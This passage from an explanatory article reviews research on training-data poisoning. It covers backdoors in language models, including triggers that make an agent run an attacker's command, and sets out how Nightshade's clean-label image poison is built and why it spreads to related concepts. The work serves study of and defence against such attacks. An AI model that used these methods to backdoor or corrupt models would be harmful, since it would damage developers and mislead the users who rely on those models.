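Research on language models seems to contradict this. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever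 the trigger appeared.

One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which had seen more than 20 times as much clean text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

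The two results are compatible, because a rare trigger has almost no clean competition. Ordinary web text practically never contains the attacker's phrase, so more of it gives the model no reason to respond to that phrase differently. "Dog" appears in clean captions all the time, usually with a picture of a dog, and collecting more data brings in more of these correct examples. As a rough sketch, which neither group proposed, the amount of poison needed could be written as

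n ≈ n₀ + r · f · N

Here n₀ is the minimum number of samples needed to learn the association, N is the number of clean training samples, f is the share of them related to the targeted word, and r is the amount of poison needed to offset one related clean sample. For Nightshade, r is about 0.02 when the model is trained from scratch. With a nonsense trigger, f is close to zero, so the attack needs about n₀ samples regardless of the dataset's size. With "dragon", f is 0.00104, so the second term grows with the dataset.

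By contrast, all the clean data counteract broad poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative loss roughly followed C · εᵃ, where ε is the share of poison and C and a are fitted constants. The exponent a varied with model size and training duration, but the damage depended on the share of poison, so the same number of corrupted documents would do less harm in a larger dataset.

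Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. They then tested the patch on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. The network classified 9.8% of these images as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the share rose to 60.5%.

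Their explanation is that the poison on its own is ambiguous. The network can't tell whether the label 7 goes with the patch or with the digits 0 to 4, and the clean images settle the question. They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones apart from the trigger, and a and c are constants that reflect how strongly training resists each kind of change. As similar clean data accumulate, the last term shrinks towards zero and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This holds only if the clean examples never contain the trigger, but they do when the trigger is an everyday word like "dog". Clean pictures of castles might still help an attack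 on "dog" by making it clearer which word goes with the cats, but Clarke and colleagues didn't test image generators.

For language models, too, the minimum number of poisoned documents, n₀, depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn, so 250 isn't a universal constant. Souly and colleagues tested fairly simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer, which is harder, using a backdoor that had to survive several later stages of clean training. With a rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the earlier study, their largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With about 500,000 documents, the rate was 20%. These were single runs, and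 the rate was just 0.8% with an intermediate amount of poison, so the low figures are noisy.

Hu and colleagues also tried an ordinary-looking trigger, any file path containing the name of a particular company. At the highest level of poisoning, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with an average of 10.5% for the rare string. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the path was part of the user's own request while the rare string sat in text attached to an unrelated task. Still, the result shows that a trigger doesn't have to be a strange string to work. Clean text probably has few examples of how to handle such a path, so the poison has little to compete with. "Dog" is harder to corrupt because the clean data already contain many correct examples.

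## How does Nightshade make each sample count?

Each mislabelled picture has only a weak effect on the model, and anyone who opens one can see that the caption is wrong. Shan and colleagues presented Nightshade at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They designed it so that each sample would change the model more and each picture would appear to match its caption, both to people and to automatic filters.

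A poisoned pair has the most influence when its picture has nothing to do with its caption, but such a pair is also the easiest to catch. Nightshade avoids this problem with clean-label samples, in which the picture appears to match the caption but the features that an image encoder extracts from it do not.

### Why a few consistent samples can outweigh many varied ones

Each training pair's gradient pushes the model's weights in some direction. The poison changes what the model draws for "dog" only if its combined push is stronger than that of the clean data.

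Clean pictures of dogs produce gradients that point in many directions. One picture might show a terrier in deep snow, another a cartoon dog on a mug, and a third a litter of puppies with a caption mostly about the breeder. Much of what the network learns from them is about snow, mugs and breeders, and those parts of the gradients largely cancel out.

As a rough estimate, suppose each poisoned pair pushes the model with a strength of 1. If 100 pairs push in the same direction, their total strength is 100. Pushes in random directions mostly cancel, so n pairs have a total strength of only about √n, and it would take about 10,000 pairs to reach 100.

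Real pictures of dogs aren't that random, because nearly all of them contain a dog. Write m for the part of the push that clean images share, s for the scattered part and g for the push of one poisoned pair. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean pairs, the comparison is roughly between

n_p · g and n_c · m + √n_c · s

When there are many clean images, the shared part of their pushes dominates, and the poison needed should rise in proportion to the clean data. Shan and colleagues measured this linear relationship, with the poison needed equal to about 2% of the related clean images. If the clean pushes were purely scattered, doubling the clean data would raise the requirement by only about 41%. Taken literally, the 2% figure means that an average related clean image does about a fiftieth as much to protect "dog" as one Nightshade sample does to corrupt it. The formula is only a sketch, and the related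 images include puppies and wolves, which probably affect "dog" less directly.

If the model is pretrained, clean data counteracts the poison even less at the start. The model already generates dogs well, so the average gradient from clean dog pictures is close to zero. These pictures counteract the poison only once it has started to change what the model generates for the word "dog".

Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the training data or the model's weights, and so can't calculate these gradients to choose the most harmful samples directly. They rely instead on two rules of thumb. First, the captions should focus on the targeted concept, so that the gradient updates fall on the weights tied to that word. Second, the images should all carry the features of a single unrelated destination concept. An unrelated concept makes the network's error large, which strengthens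 the gradient, and using the same concept in every sample keeps the gradient's direction consistent.

The high success rates probably depend partly on training that stops well short of a perfect fit, not only on consistency. A network that fitted its training data perfectly would draw cats only as often as they appeared in that data, however alike the cats were.

### From an ordinary photo to a poisoned one

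The attacker starts with a collection of ordinary captioned pictures and ranks the captions by how close an open model's text encoder places them to the targeted word. If the word is "dog", "A dog sitting on grass" would rank well above a long caption about a family holiday that mentions the dog at the end. The attacker takes captions from near the top, along with the natural pictures that came with them.

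This choice may also help explain why 2% can be enough. People often prompt image generators with short phrases such as "a photo of a dog", as Shan and colleagues did in their main tests. Many clean captions from the web look nothing like these prompts, so the poison makes up more than 2% of the captions that resemble them.

Next, the attacker needs pictures of the destination concept, called anchors, to serve as targets for the perturbations. Shan and colleagues have the open model generate cats from a plain prompt, because cat photos from the web vary as much as dog photos and would make the poison samples inconsistent in the same way. The generated pictures tend to be typical examples with few distractions.

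Finally, the attacker matches each natural dog photo with an anchor and changes the photo's pixels slightly until its features resemble the anchor's. The poisoned sample is the altered photo with its original caption. The anchor never goes into the training data. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, the altered photo should still look like a dog to standard image classifiers as well as to people.

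### The objective

Shan and colleagues compute the perturbation δ by minimising

‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

Here x is the natural picture of a dog, x_a is the cat anchor, and F is the open model's image encoder.

The first term is the squared distance between the features of the altered dog and those of the cat. With no perturbation it is large, because a dog and a cat have different features. It would reach zero only if the encoder produced the same features for both pictures. Because the encoder is a neural network, software can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect this distance, adjust all the pixels together to reduce it, and repeat.

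The second term stops this process from repainting the dog as a cat, which would also bring the distance to zero. It uses LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look by comparing them with a neural network trained on images. LPIPS follows human judgement better than a count of changed pixels does. For example, shifting a whole photo sideways by one pixel changes nearly every pixel value, but hardly anyone would notice.

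The budget p sets how much visible change the attacker will accept. As long as the change is below the budget, the second term is zero and only the feature distance matters. Above the budget, the second term adds a penalty equal to α times the excess. If the budget were 1, a change of 0.9 would add no penalty and a change of 1.2 would add 0.2α.

A small visible change can move an image's features only a limited distance. If the altered dog had exactly the same latent as the cat, the model's decoder would turn that latent into a picture of the cat. In practice the latent will usually lie somewhere between the two, and a tighter limit on the visible change keeps it closer to the dog. Each sample then trains the model less strongly towards the cat, so the attacker should need more of them.

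Glaze uses almost the same objective as Nightshade but chooses its targets differently. Its target for each painting is a restyled version of that painting, so two treated pictures may share a target style but not target content. Nightshade's targets are all typical examples of one concept, and Nightshade also selects the captions. The difference in targets is a plausible reason why the adapted version of Glaze needed about 800 samples, but the methods differ in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't show how much each choice contributes.

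Wu and colleagues found some evidence that perturbing a picture can make it more effective as poison. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures with the same kind of false caption, either unaltered or perturbed so that a captioning model would generate that caption. Across six combinations of dataset and captioning model, the perturbed pictures had success rates 1 to 10 percentage points higher. They also produced a larger training error, which Wu and colleagues suggest makes the network change more at each step. On SDXL the perturbed pictures did only one point better (94% against 93%), and on FLUX the unaltered pictures did slightly better (100% against 99%), perhaps because there was little room left to improve. The result supports the general idea that larger errors make stronger poison, but it isn't a direct test of Nightshade, whose perturbations have a different purpose.

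### Results on four models

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on the same four models and 121 concepts they had used to test the mislabelled pictures. They generated 1,000 images for each test and again scored them with CLIP and human raters.

With 50 samples, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. The success rate was 85% with 100 samples on SDXL, and above 84% with 200 samples on all four models. Most of the effect therefore comes from the first 50 to 100 samples.

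Nightshade needs far fewer samples than poisoning with mislabelled pictures. Reaching the same 85% on SDXL took 750 mislabelled pictures, compared with 100 Nightshade samples. In the model trained from scratch, 50 Nightshade samples did about as well as 500 mislabelled pairs.

The attack success rate leaves out some of the damage. Even when a poisoned model drew an image that counted as the targeted concept, the image was often malformed, like a dog with six legs. Shan and colleagues asked their raters whether the images that had counted as correct were usable. The raters judged 40% of them usable with 25 poisoned samples, and only 20% with 50. A user who wants a decent picture of a dog would therefore notice a problem even when the attack success rate was still moderate.

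With 1,000 images per test, the standard error for a true rate of 85% is about one percentage point. This doesn't account for differences between training runs, because all 1,000 images from one poisoned model come from a single run. The results across 121 concepts are better evidence that the attack works generally.

#### Inside the network

Poisoning changed the cross-attention maps as expected from Nightshade's design. Shan and colleagues plotted the maps for Stable Diffusion 2 after poisoning "hat" with bananas and "handbag" with forks, using 200 samples each. The weights for each word outlined the right object in the clean model, but outlined a banana and a fork, respectively, in the poisoned one.

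Ding and colleagues saw the same thing when they tied "bird" to chandeliers. Ding is also the second author of the Nightshade paper, so their study isn't independent confirmation. Both sets of maps are a few chosen examples, so they are best read as illustrations of the mechanism. The success rates support it more broadly.

#### Longer prompts

An attack could work well on "a photo of a dog" but fail on the prompts people actually write, so Shan and colleagues tested more than 300 prompts for each poisoned concept. Some put the concept in an unusual place, such as a rainforest, and others asked for a view from behind, a painting in a famous artist's style or an odd colour. They generated five images for each prompt, using models poisoned with 200 samples.

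The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with every kind of prompt, almost the same rate as with the plain one. If the poison had worked only because its captions resembled the test prompt, the rate should have fallen as the prompts became less like the captions. The network seems to have learned something about the word itself, which carries over to sentences that weren't in the poison.

### Why sample counts don't compare across studies

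Nightshade is known for needing about 100 samples, but other experiments have reached high success rates with similar numbers of plain mislabelled pictures. Wu and colleagues used 125 for each concept and got a success rate of 93% on SDXL. Compared with Shan and colleagues' figure of 750, this seems to make ordinary mislabelling almost as efficient as Nightshade.

The size of the training set explains most of the discrepancy.

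| Test on SDXL | Type of poison | Poisoned pairs per concept | Pairs in the update | Share of the update | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Mislabelled | 750 | 50,000 or 100,000 | about 1.5% or 0.75% | 85% |
| Shan and colleagues | Nightshade | 100 | 50,000 or 100,000 | about 0.2% or 0.1% | 85% |
| Wu and colleagues | Mislabelled | 125 | 12,500 | 1% | 93% |

The first two rows give shares for both update sizes in the paper, assuming that both of Shan and colleagues' tests used the same amount of clean data. Measured as a share, the mislabelled pictures performed similarly in the two studies, and Nightshade needed a share several times smaller.

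Wu and colleagues also poisoned 25 concepts at once, so a quarter of their training data was false, which alone may have made the model easier to corrupt. The clearest evidence for Nightshade's efficiency is therefore the comparison within Shan and colleagues' own experiments, which used the same models, concepts and scoring for both kinds of poison.

### When the attacker has the wrong model

A perturbation depends on the encoder the attacker used to compute it. A company that keeps its model private may use a different encoder, which could encode the altered dog image as an ordinary dog.

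Shan and colleagues tested this by computing poison with each of their four models and training each of the four on it. Success rates ranged from 72%, for the worst mismatched pair, to 96%, for a case where the attacker and the trainer had the same model. Even the lowest rate is far above the failure rate of less than 8% measured with CLIP for clean models. Poison computed with SDXL transferred best. Shan and colleagues think this is because SDXL is a stronger model and extracts features that other models are more likely to share.

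Two years later, Wu and colleagues wrote that clean-label poison computed for one model probably has little effect on others, because the attacker has to know the target model's feature space. They name Nightshade as an example of this kind of poison. Four of Nightshade's six authors, including Shan, also worked on the later paper.

This is hard to reconcile with a table whose lowest figure is 72%. The later claim comes in a passage about why an attacker might prefer to target the captioning model. The passage gives a reason for the claim but no measurement, so on its own it doesn't overturn the earlier experiment.

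The reasoning has some basis, however, because perturbations often fit one encoder too closely. In Wu and colleagues' own tests on captioning models, perturbations computed for one model fooled unfamiliar ones less than 1% of the time. Those tests involved a different task and different encoders, but they show that a perturbation can work very well on one network and be almost useless on another.

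The two positions may both be right for different groups of models. Stable Diffusion 2 and the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch are both latent diffusion models of the kind Rombach and colleagues introduced. SDXL's image encoder has newly trained weights but the same architecture as the one in earlier Stable Diffusion versions. Encoders this similar probably share many weaknesses, so good transfer among them wouldn't be very surprising.

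The attack also worked on DeepFloyd, which this account doesn't explain. DeepFloyd works directly on pixels, generating a very small picture and then enlarging it, and has no latent encoder like Stable Diffusion's. A perturbation that gives a dog photo a cat-like latent in Stable Diffusion should in theory matter much less to DeepFloyd. Perhaps the perturbations contain faint traces of real cat features that other networks can also detect. Research on image classifiers has found that some perturbations carry over between quite different networks, but the transfer rates alone can't show whether this explanation is correct.

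It is unclear whether the 72% figure carries over to newer models. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use encoders that store sixteen numbers for each location in the latent, whereas those in earlier Stable Diffusion models and SDXL store four. The extra numbers preserve more of the original picture, so the newer encoders may treat a slightly altered dog image differently, which could make the attack weaker or stronger.

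### Has anyone else reproduced it?

No group outside the original team appears to have published a replication of Nightshade's main result. No one seems to have published a test of Nightshade's own images on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, either. Hobbyists may have run informal tests, but these may lack the controls needed to confirm a success rate.

Wu and colleagues' high success rates on FLUX don't show whether Nightshade would work on that model. Their poison used false captions, which mislead any model trained on them, whatever encoder it uses. A Nightshade sample has a true caption, so its effect depends entirely on how the encoder represents the image.

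Nightshade scored very low in the nearest thing to an outside test. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on LoRA plugins, small add-on files that change what an image generator draws without replacing the whole model. It compared a new method with several earlier ones, including Nightshade. Each method had 50 training samples, a fifth of them poisoned. The aim was to make the generator add something the attacker wanted, such as a brand's logo when the user mentions sportswear.

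Nightshade succeeded 6% of the time with the logo, 1% with nudity, and never with gore or a phishing message. The 6% is weak evidence that the attack worked, since plugins that nobody had attacked produced the logo 4% of the time.

This experiment tested Nightshade in a different setting, so its poor result isn't a failed replication. Chen, Li and colleagues put ten poisoned images into a plugin, whereas Shan and colleagues had put 50 to 200 into the training data of a full model. A LoRA plugin also has far fewer adjustable numbers than the model it modifies, which limits what it can learn from a few examples. Chen, Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's chosen content appeared, which is stricter than checking whether the targeted concept was missing. The other earlier methods did about as badly, with no success rate above 7.4%, so the setting seems to explain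 the poor results more than any weakness specific to Nightshade. Chen, Li and colleagues themselves say that attacks built for full training on large datasets aren't directly comparable.

Their result still limits what can be claimed. Someone who slips ten Nightshade images into the training data for a hobbyist's small plugin shouldn't expect the success rates measured on base models, even if those images make up 20% of the data. A large share of poisoned images doesn't help if the total number of samples is too small for the network to learn the new association.

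Other outside work has tested whether Nightshade's images can be detected. *LightShed*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, learns to recognise the perturbations from examples made with the freely available tool, and it caught 99.98% of the treated images. The perturbations are therefore regular enough for another network to learn, as expected from samples designed to push a model in the same direction. But detecting a perturbation doesn't show that it would have corrupted a model, so a replication has to include the training run.

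An outside group could repeat the SDXL test with 100 Nightshade samples for one concept, then try the same images on FLUX. Many research groups could manage this because the updates to pretrained models were small. So far, the evidence that about 100 samples are enough comes from one laboratory, which tested models released in 2023 or earlier.

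## Does the damage stay with the targeted concept?

The damage spreads from the targeted concept to words with similar meanings, an effect that Shan and colleagues call bleed-through. Poisoning "dog", for example, also damages "puppy" and "husky". If the attacker poisons only one concept, the model can still generate most others. When attackers poison a hundred or more, the model starts to fail even on prompts that nobody targeted.

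### Damage to related words

Shan and colleagues poisoned single concepts in SDXL with Nightshade and prompted the model for about 2,000 concepts. They grouped these concepts by how far their text encoder vectors were from the targeted word's vector. The last three columns give the attack success rate for each number of poisoned samples.

| Distance from the targeted word | Average number of concepts | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
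|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the targeted concept) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Above 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Clean models fail this test up to 8% of the time, so the 5% failure rate in the last row, which covers 96% of the concepts, means no measurable damage. But the damage reaches further than the researchers' cutoff of 4.8 for related words. The failure rate was 22% for words at a distance of 6 to 9, with only 100 samples.

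Extra poison samples mainly widen the damage. Going from 100 to 300 samples raises the failure rate by 12 percentage points for the targeted concept but by 33 points for concepts at a distance of 6 to 9, a range that contains many more words. With the failure rate of the most distant group subtracted, the damage to other concepts is equivalent to completely ruining about 21 of them with 100 samples and about 41 with 300. That is still only 1% to 2% of the concepts tested.

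Some bleed-through is to be expected from the way cross-attention works. Suppose poisoning changes the matrix that produces the words' keys or values by ΔW, and let a and b be the vectors for "dog" and "puppy". The changes in the two words' keys or values can differ by at most

‖ΔW·a − ΔW·b‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖a − b‖

If the vectors are close together, any change that makes "dog" produce a cat has nearly the same effect on "puppy". Both words depend on the same weights, which also helps explain why clean pictures of puppies make "dog" harder to poison.

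The choice of captions also affects how far the damage spreads. In one variant, Shan and colleagues chose captions close in meaning to the targeted word, whether or not they contained it. With 200 samples, the success rate on concepts at a distance of 3 to 6 from the target rose from 79% to 90%, while the rate on the targeted concept fell from 96% to 94%. Concepts more than 9 away were still unaffected.

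### Styles and artists

Poisoning can also damage prompts that are related to the targeted concept but far from it in the text encoder's embedding space. "Fantasy art" and "a dragon" are far apart there because one is a genre and the other a creature, but they often appear together in pictures. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" with 200 samples, SDXL also failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan", which names a well-known fantasy artist but doesn't mention fantasy. The model still responded correctly to a prompt for Van Gogh's style.

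These were a few example images, but a larger test on artists' names gave a similar result. For each of 28 styles, the researchers poisoned the style's name, then prompted for artists associated with it (195 in total) without mentioning the style, for instance "a painting by Picasso" after an attack on "cubism". Across their four models, the attack succeeded 77% to 81% of the time with 100 poison samples, 91% to 96% with 200, and 96% to 99% with 300.

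The results don't include a clean model's failure rate on the same prompts, and that rate could be well above zero. Picasso painted in several styles, so a good imitation of his work won't always look cubist. But the poisoned models' failure rate rises steadily with the amount of poison, so the attack must cause a fair part of it.

Shan and colleagues don't trace how the damage spreads from a style to an artist. The network probably uses many of the same learned features for Picasso's paintings and for cubism in general, in which case an attack on one would alter the other.

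### Rewording the prompt

A company that discovered the attack might try to avoid it by automatically replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in every prompt. This wouldn't work, because the damage bleeds through to related words. With 200 poison samples, prompts using the words closest to "dog" failed 94% of the time, almost as often as prompts using "dog" itself. The only group of words that escaped damage was at a distance of more than 9 from "dog", and a word that distant is unlikely to have a similar meaning.

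Adding more words around the concept doesn't help much either. Shan and colleagues put the poisoned concept into 20 prompts of over 30 words each from Midjourney's showcase website, and the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. They didn't test prompts that describe a dog without using "dog" or any similar word, so such a description might still work if it's long enough.

Bleed-through also makes the attack easier to notice. A trainer who tested 100 of the 2,000 concepts at random would have a 5% chance of including the targeted one, but about a 60% chance of including either it or a concept within a distance of 6.

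### Two poisoned concepts in one prompt

Separate attacks on one model can affect the same image. Shan and colleagues poisoned a model twice, with 100 samples tying "dog" to cats and 100 tying "fantasy art" to impressionism. In the example images, a prompt containing both targeted concepts produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style, which fits the idea that each attack changes what a particular word contributes to the picture.

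### Wider damage when there is no clean data

In an earlier experiment, the effects of a single attack spread much further. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that tested mislabelled captions, studied an attacker who controls a model's fine-tuning and then passes the model on. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on copies of a hateful meme, all captioned "a photo of a cat".

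With 20 samples, the model drew images resembling the meme when prompted for a cat, as intended, but also when prompted for "dog", "truck" and "airplane". General quality also fell. For one meme, FID on 2,000 ordinary prompts rose from 40.4 to 91.9. These scores aren't comparable with Nightshade's, because FID depends on the number of images and Shan and colleagues used 20,000.

Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute the spread to conceptual similarity. To measure the similarity between two prompts, they used the clean model to generate 100 images for each, converted the images to vectors with BLIP, an image-and-text model, and averaged the similarity over all pairs. Even "truck", the concept least similar to "cat", scored 60%. The more similar a concept was to the targeted one, the more its images resembled the meme.

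The pattern matches Nightshade's bleed-through, but it comes from only four concepts. The test prompts also began with "a photo of a", like the poisoned captions, so the model may partly have learned to connect that phrase with the meme. This can't be the only cause, since quality also fell on ordinary prompts.

A more important difference is that the fine-tuning data contained only poisoned samples. Shan and colleagues mixed theirs with at least 50,000 clean pairs, including many pictures of vehicles. Training on those pairs would have penalised the network for drawing anything but a truck when prompted for one. This is a likely reason Nightshade did not affect distant concepts, though neither group ran the comparison that would confirm it.

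### Many narrow attacks on one model

Several groups could independently poison the same model, each to protect its own work. Shan and colleagues tested the combined effect by picking random nouns from the training data, poisoning each with 100 Nightshade samples, and measuring the model's overall quality on 20,000 general prompts. The model broke down, an effect that Ding and colleagues later named "implosion."

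The table gives the results for SDXL, which was updated on new data, and for the smaller model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch on a million clean pairs. The sample totals and shares are calculated. SDXL has two shares, one for an update of 100,000 clean pairs and one for an update of 50,000.

| Model | Concepts poisoned | Total poisoned samples | Share of training data | Alignment score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
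|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL | 100 | 10,000 | 9% or 17% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL | 250 | 25,000 | 20% or 33% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL | 500 | 50,000 | 33% or 50% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| Trained from scratch | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| Trained from scratch | 250 | 25,000 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 500 | 50,000 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
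| Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 100,000 | 9.1% | 0.22 | 44.2 |
| Random noise | – | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

Small differences in alignment score matter because random noise scores 0.20, only 0.13 below SDXL before poisoning. Poisoning 100 concepts reduced that gap by nearly half, poisoning 250 reduced it by about 70%, and poisoning 500 reduced it by over 90%. With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL scored worse on both measures than AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017.

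Each attack on SDXL made up at most 0.2% of the new data, but 250 of them together made up at least 20%, which is about the share that earlier researchers studying classifiers considered necessary for broad poisoning. Implosion therefore took no less poisoned data than broad poisoning in this test, though no single attacker has to supply all of it.

The model trained from scratch complicates this, because its score fell to 0.24 at a share of only 4.8%. At a share of about 9%, it scored 0.22 with 1,000 poisoned concepts, while SDXL scored 0.27 with 100. The number of concepts may therefore matter as well as the share, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

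It also isn't clear how many poisoned images the same damage would require at full scale. If the damage depends on the poisoned share of the training set, 4.8% of 600 million pairs would be about 30 million images. If it depends only on having 100 samples for each of 500 concepts, 50,000 would be enough, which is about 600 times fewer. Shan and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

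### Could overlapping bleed-through explain it?

With enough attacks, the damaged areas around the targeted words would start to overlap. In the bleed-through test, an average of 18 other concepts lay within a distance of 6 of the targeted one. If attackers poisoned 100 of the 2,000 concepts at random, about 60% of the rest would have at least one poisoned concept that close. That share would rise to about 91% with 250 poisoned concepts and over 99% with 500. This rough calculation assumes every concept has the average number of neighbours, but it suggests that ordinary bleed-through could cause much of the damage.

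However, some of the damaged concepts had no close poisoned neighbours. Shan and colleagues show the decline with "a person", "a painting" and "seashell". "Seashell" is far from most other concepts, yet its pictures got noticeably worse with 250 poisoned concepts and looked like random noise with 500 to 1,000. Ding and colleagues saw the same thing with "seashell" and "balloon", which were both at a distance of more than 4.8 from every poisoned concept.

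The weak effects of many attacks might still add up. With 250 of 2,000 concepts poisoned, an average concept would have six or seven poisoned concepts at a distance of 6 to 9. Each of those attacks has a different destination concept, so their combined effect wouldn't produce a recognisable picture.

Shan and colleagues suggest instead that attacks on many specific concepts may gradually damage the coarse features that all pictures share. An image generator settles these features first, such as a medium-sized animal, and then refines them into a dog. Shan and colleagues also suspect that so many mismatched pairs make it harder for the model to learn any connection between text and images. They left both ideas for later work.

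### The theory of alignment difficulty

Ding and colleagues developed the second idea into a theory. They treat cross-attention as matching two graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. In the text graph, each point is a caption's vector, and the weight of the line between two points shows how similar the captions are. The image graph does the same for pictures. The model has to learn to map each point in the text graph to the right point in the image graph, using the training pairs as examples of correct matches.

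Two kinds of clue can help. A picture and its caption should resemble each other directly, to the extent that a general model like CLIP can compare them. And the two graphs should have similar shapes, so that if two captions are close together, their pictures are too. Alignment difficulty, or AD, measures how far a set of N training pairs departs from these expectations:

AD = (β/N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − β)/N²) Σᵢ Σₖ |D_img(xᵢ, xₖ) − D_txt(yᵢ, yₖ)|

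Here xᵢ is a picture and yᵢ its caption. D is the distance between a picture and a caption, D_img between two pictures, and D_txt between two captions, all scaled from 0 to 1. The weight β balances the two terms, and Ding and colleagues set it to 0.8.

A picture of a chandelier captioned "bird" raises the first term because the picture and caption don't match. It can also raise the second term, because its caption is close to the caption of a normal bird picture but the two pictures are far apart.

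Poisoning a single concept barely changes AD. If 1% of the data is poison, the first term can rise by at most 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and the change in the second term is negligible. By comparison, the clean data in Ding and colleagues' experiments had an AD of 0.441. A dataset with one false association is therefore about as easy to learn as a clean one, and they conjecture that the model learns the false association just as well as the true ones. On their account, this is why a single attack succeeds without disturbing much else.

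#### What the proof covers

In their abstract, Ding and colleagues say they prove that AD increases with the number of poisoned concepts. However, their theorem shows only that AD increases this way for at least one arrangement of the poisoned data. It doesn't cover every arrangement an attacker might use.

The theorem also assumes that clean concepts are perfectly separated, with a distance of 0 between any two samples of the same concept and 1 between any two samples of different concepts. This makes "dog" as far from "puppy" as from "castle", which rules out the closeness between related concepts that causes bleed-through.

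Ding and colleagues conjecture that implosion occurs when enough poisoned concepts push AD beyond what the model can learn. The model would then map a caption to a weighted average of all the pictures entangled with it. An average of a bird, a chandelier and a bicycle needn't look like anything, so the output would become meaningless. The theory gives no value of AD at which this should happen, and the researchers warn against comparing AD values between datasets.

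### How well does the theory fit the experiments?

For their main test, Ding and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poisoned pairs for each targeted concept. They then prompted the model for 1,000 common concepts, half of them from the pool they had used for the attacks. They counted an image as usable if it passed both their alignment and visual appeal tests.

| Concepts poisoned | Share of data | AD, dirty-label | Usable images, dirty-label | AD, clean-label | Usable images, clean-label |
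|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 88% | 0.441 | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 58% | 0.446 | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 42% | 0.453 | 55% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 36% | 0.465 | 47% |

For both kinds of poison, AD rises and the share of usable images falls as the number of poisoned concepts grows. Clean-label poison does less damage. With 250 poisoned concepts, it did only slightly more harm than dirty-label poison did with 100. Ding and colleagues attribute this to clean-label poison's lower AD, since an altered picture of a bird still matches the caption "bird" fairly well.

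The numbers don't fully support that explanation. Clean-label poison on 500 concepts has a slightly lower AD than dirty-label poison on 100 (0.465 against 0.470), yet it leaves fewer usable images (47% against 58%). This is probably because the researchers calculate AD with CLIP, which still recognises the altered bird. The generator's own image encoder gives the bird features like those of a chandelier, so the poisoned data is harder for the generator to learn from than AD indicates. AD tracks the damage well within each kind of poison, but not between clean-label and dirty-label poison.

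#### The attacked concepts did no worse than the others

When dirty-label attacks targeted 100 concepts, 64% of images of the poisoned concepts passed the alignment test, compared with 66% for unpoisoned concepts. With clean-label poison, the poisoned concepts did better than the unpoisoned ones, at 81% compared with 72%. The individual attacks had mostly failed to replace their targets, unsurprisingly with only 40 samples each, but the model had become worse at generating both poisoned and unpoisoned concepts.

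The attention maps also show a general failure. After poisoning 500 concepts, Ding and colleagues tried prompts such as "a photo of dog wearing hat". The maps for "dog" and "hat" were both scattered noise and looked very similar. The network could apparently no longer match each word to a part of the picture.

Poisoning rarer words damaged other concepts about as much as poisoning common ones. After 500 nouns ranked between 1,501 and 2,000 by frequency were poisoned, 39% of images of other concepts were usable, compared with 38% after the 500 most frequent nouns were poisoned.

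#### Number of concepts or amount of poison?

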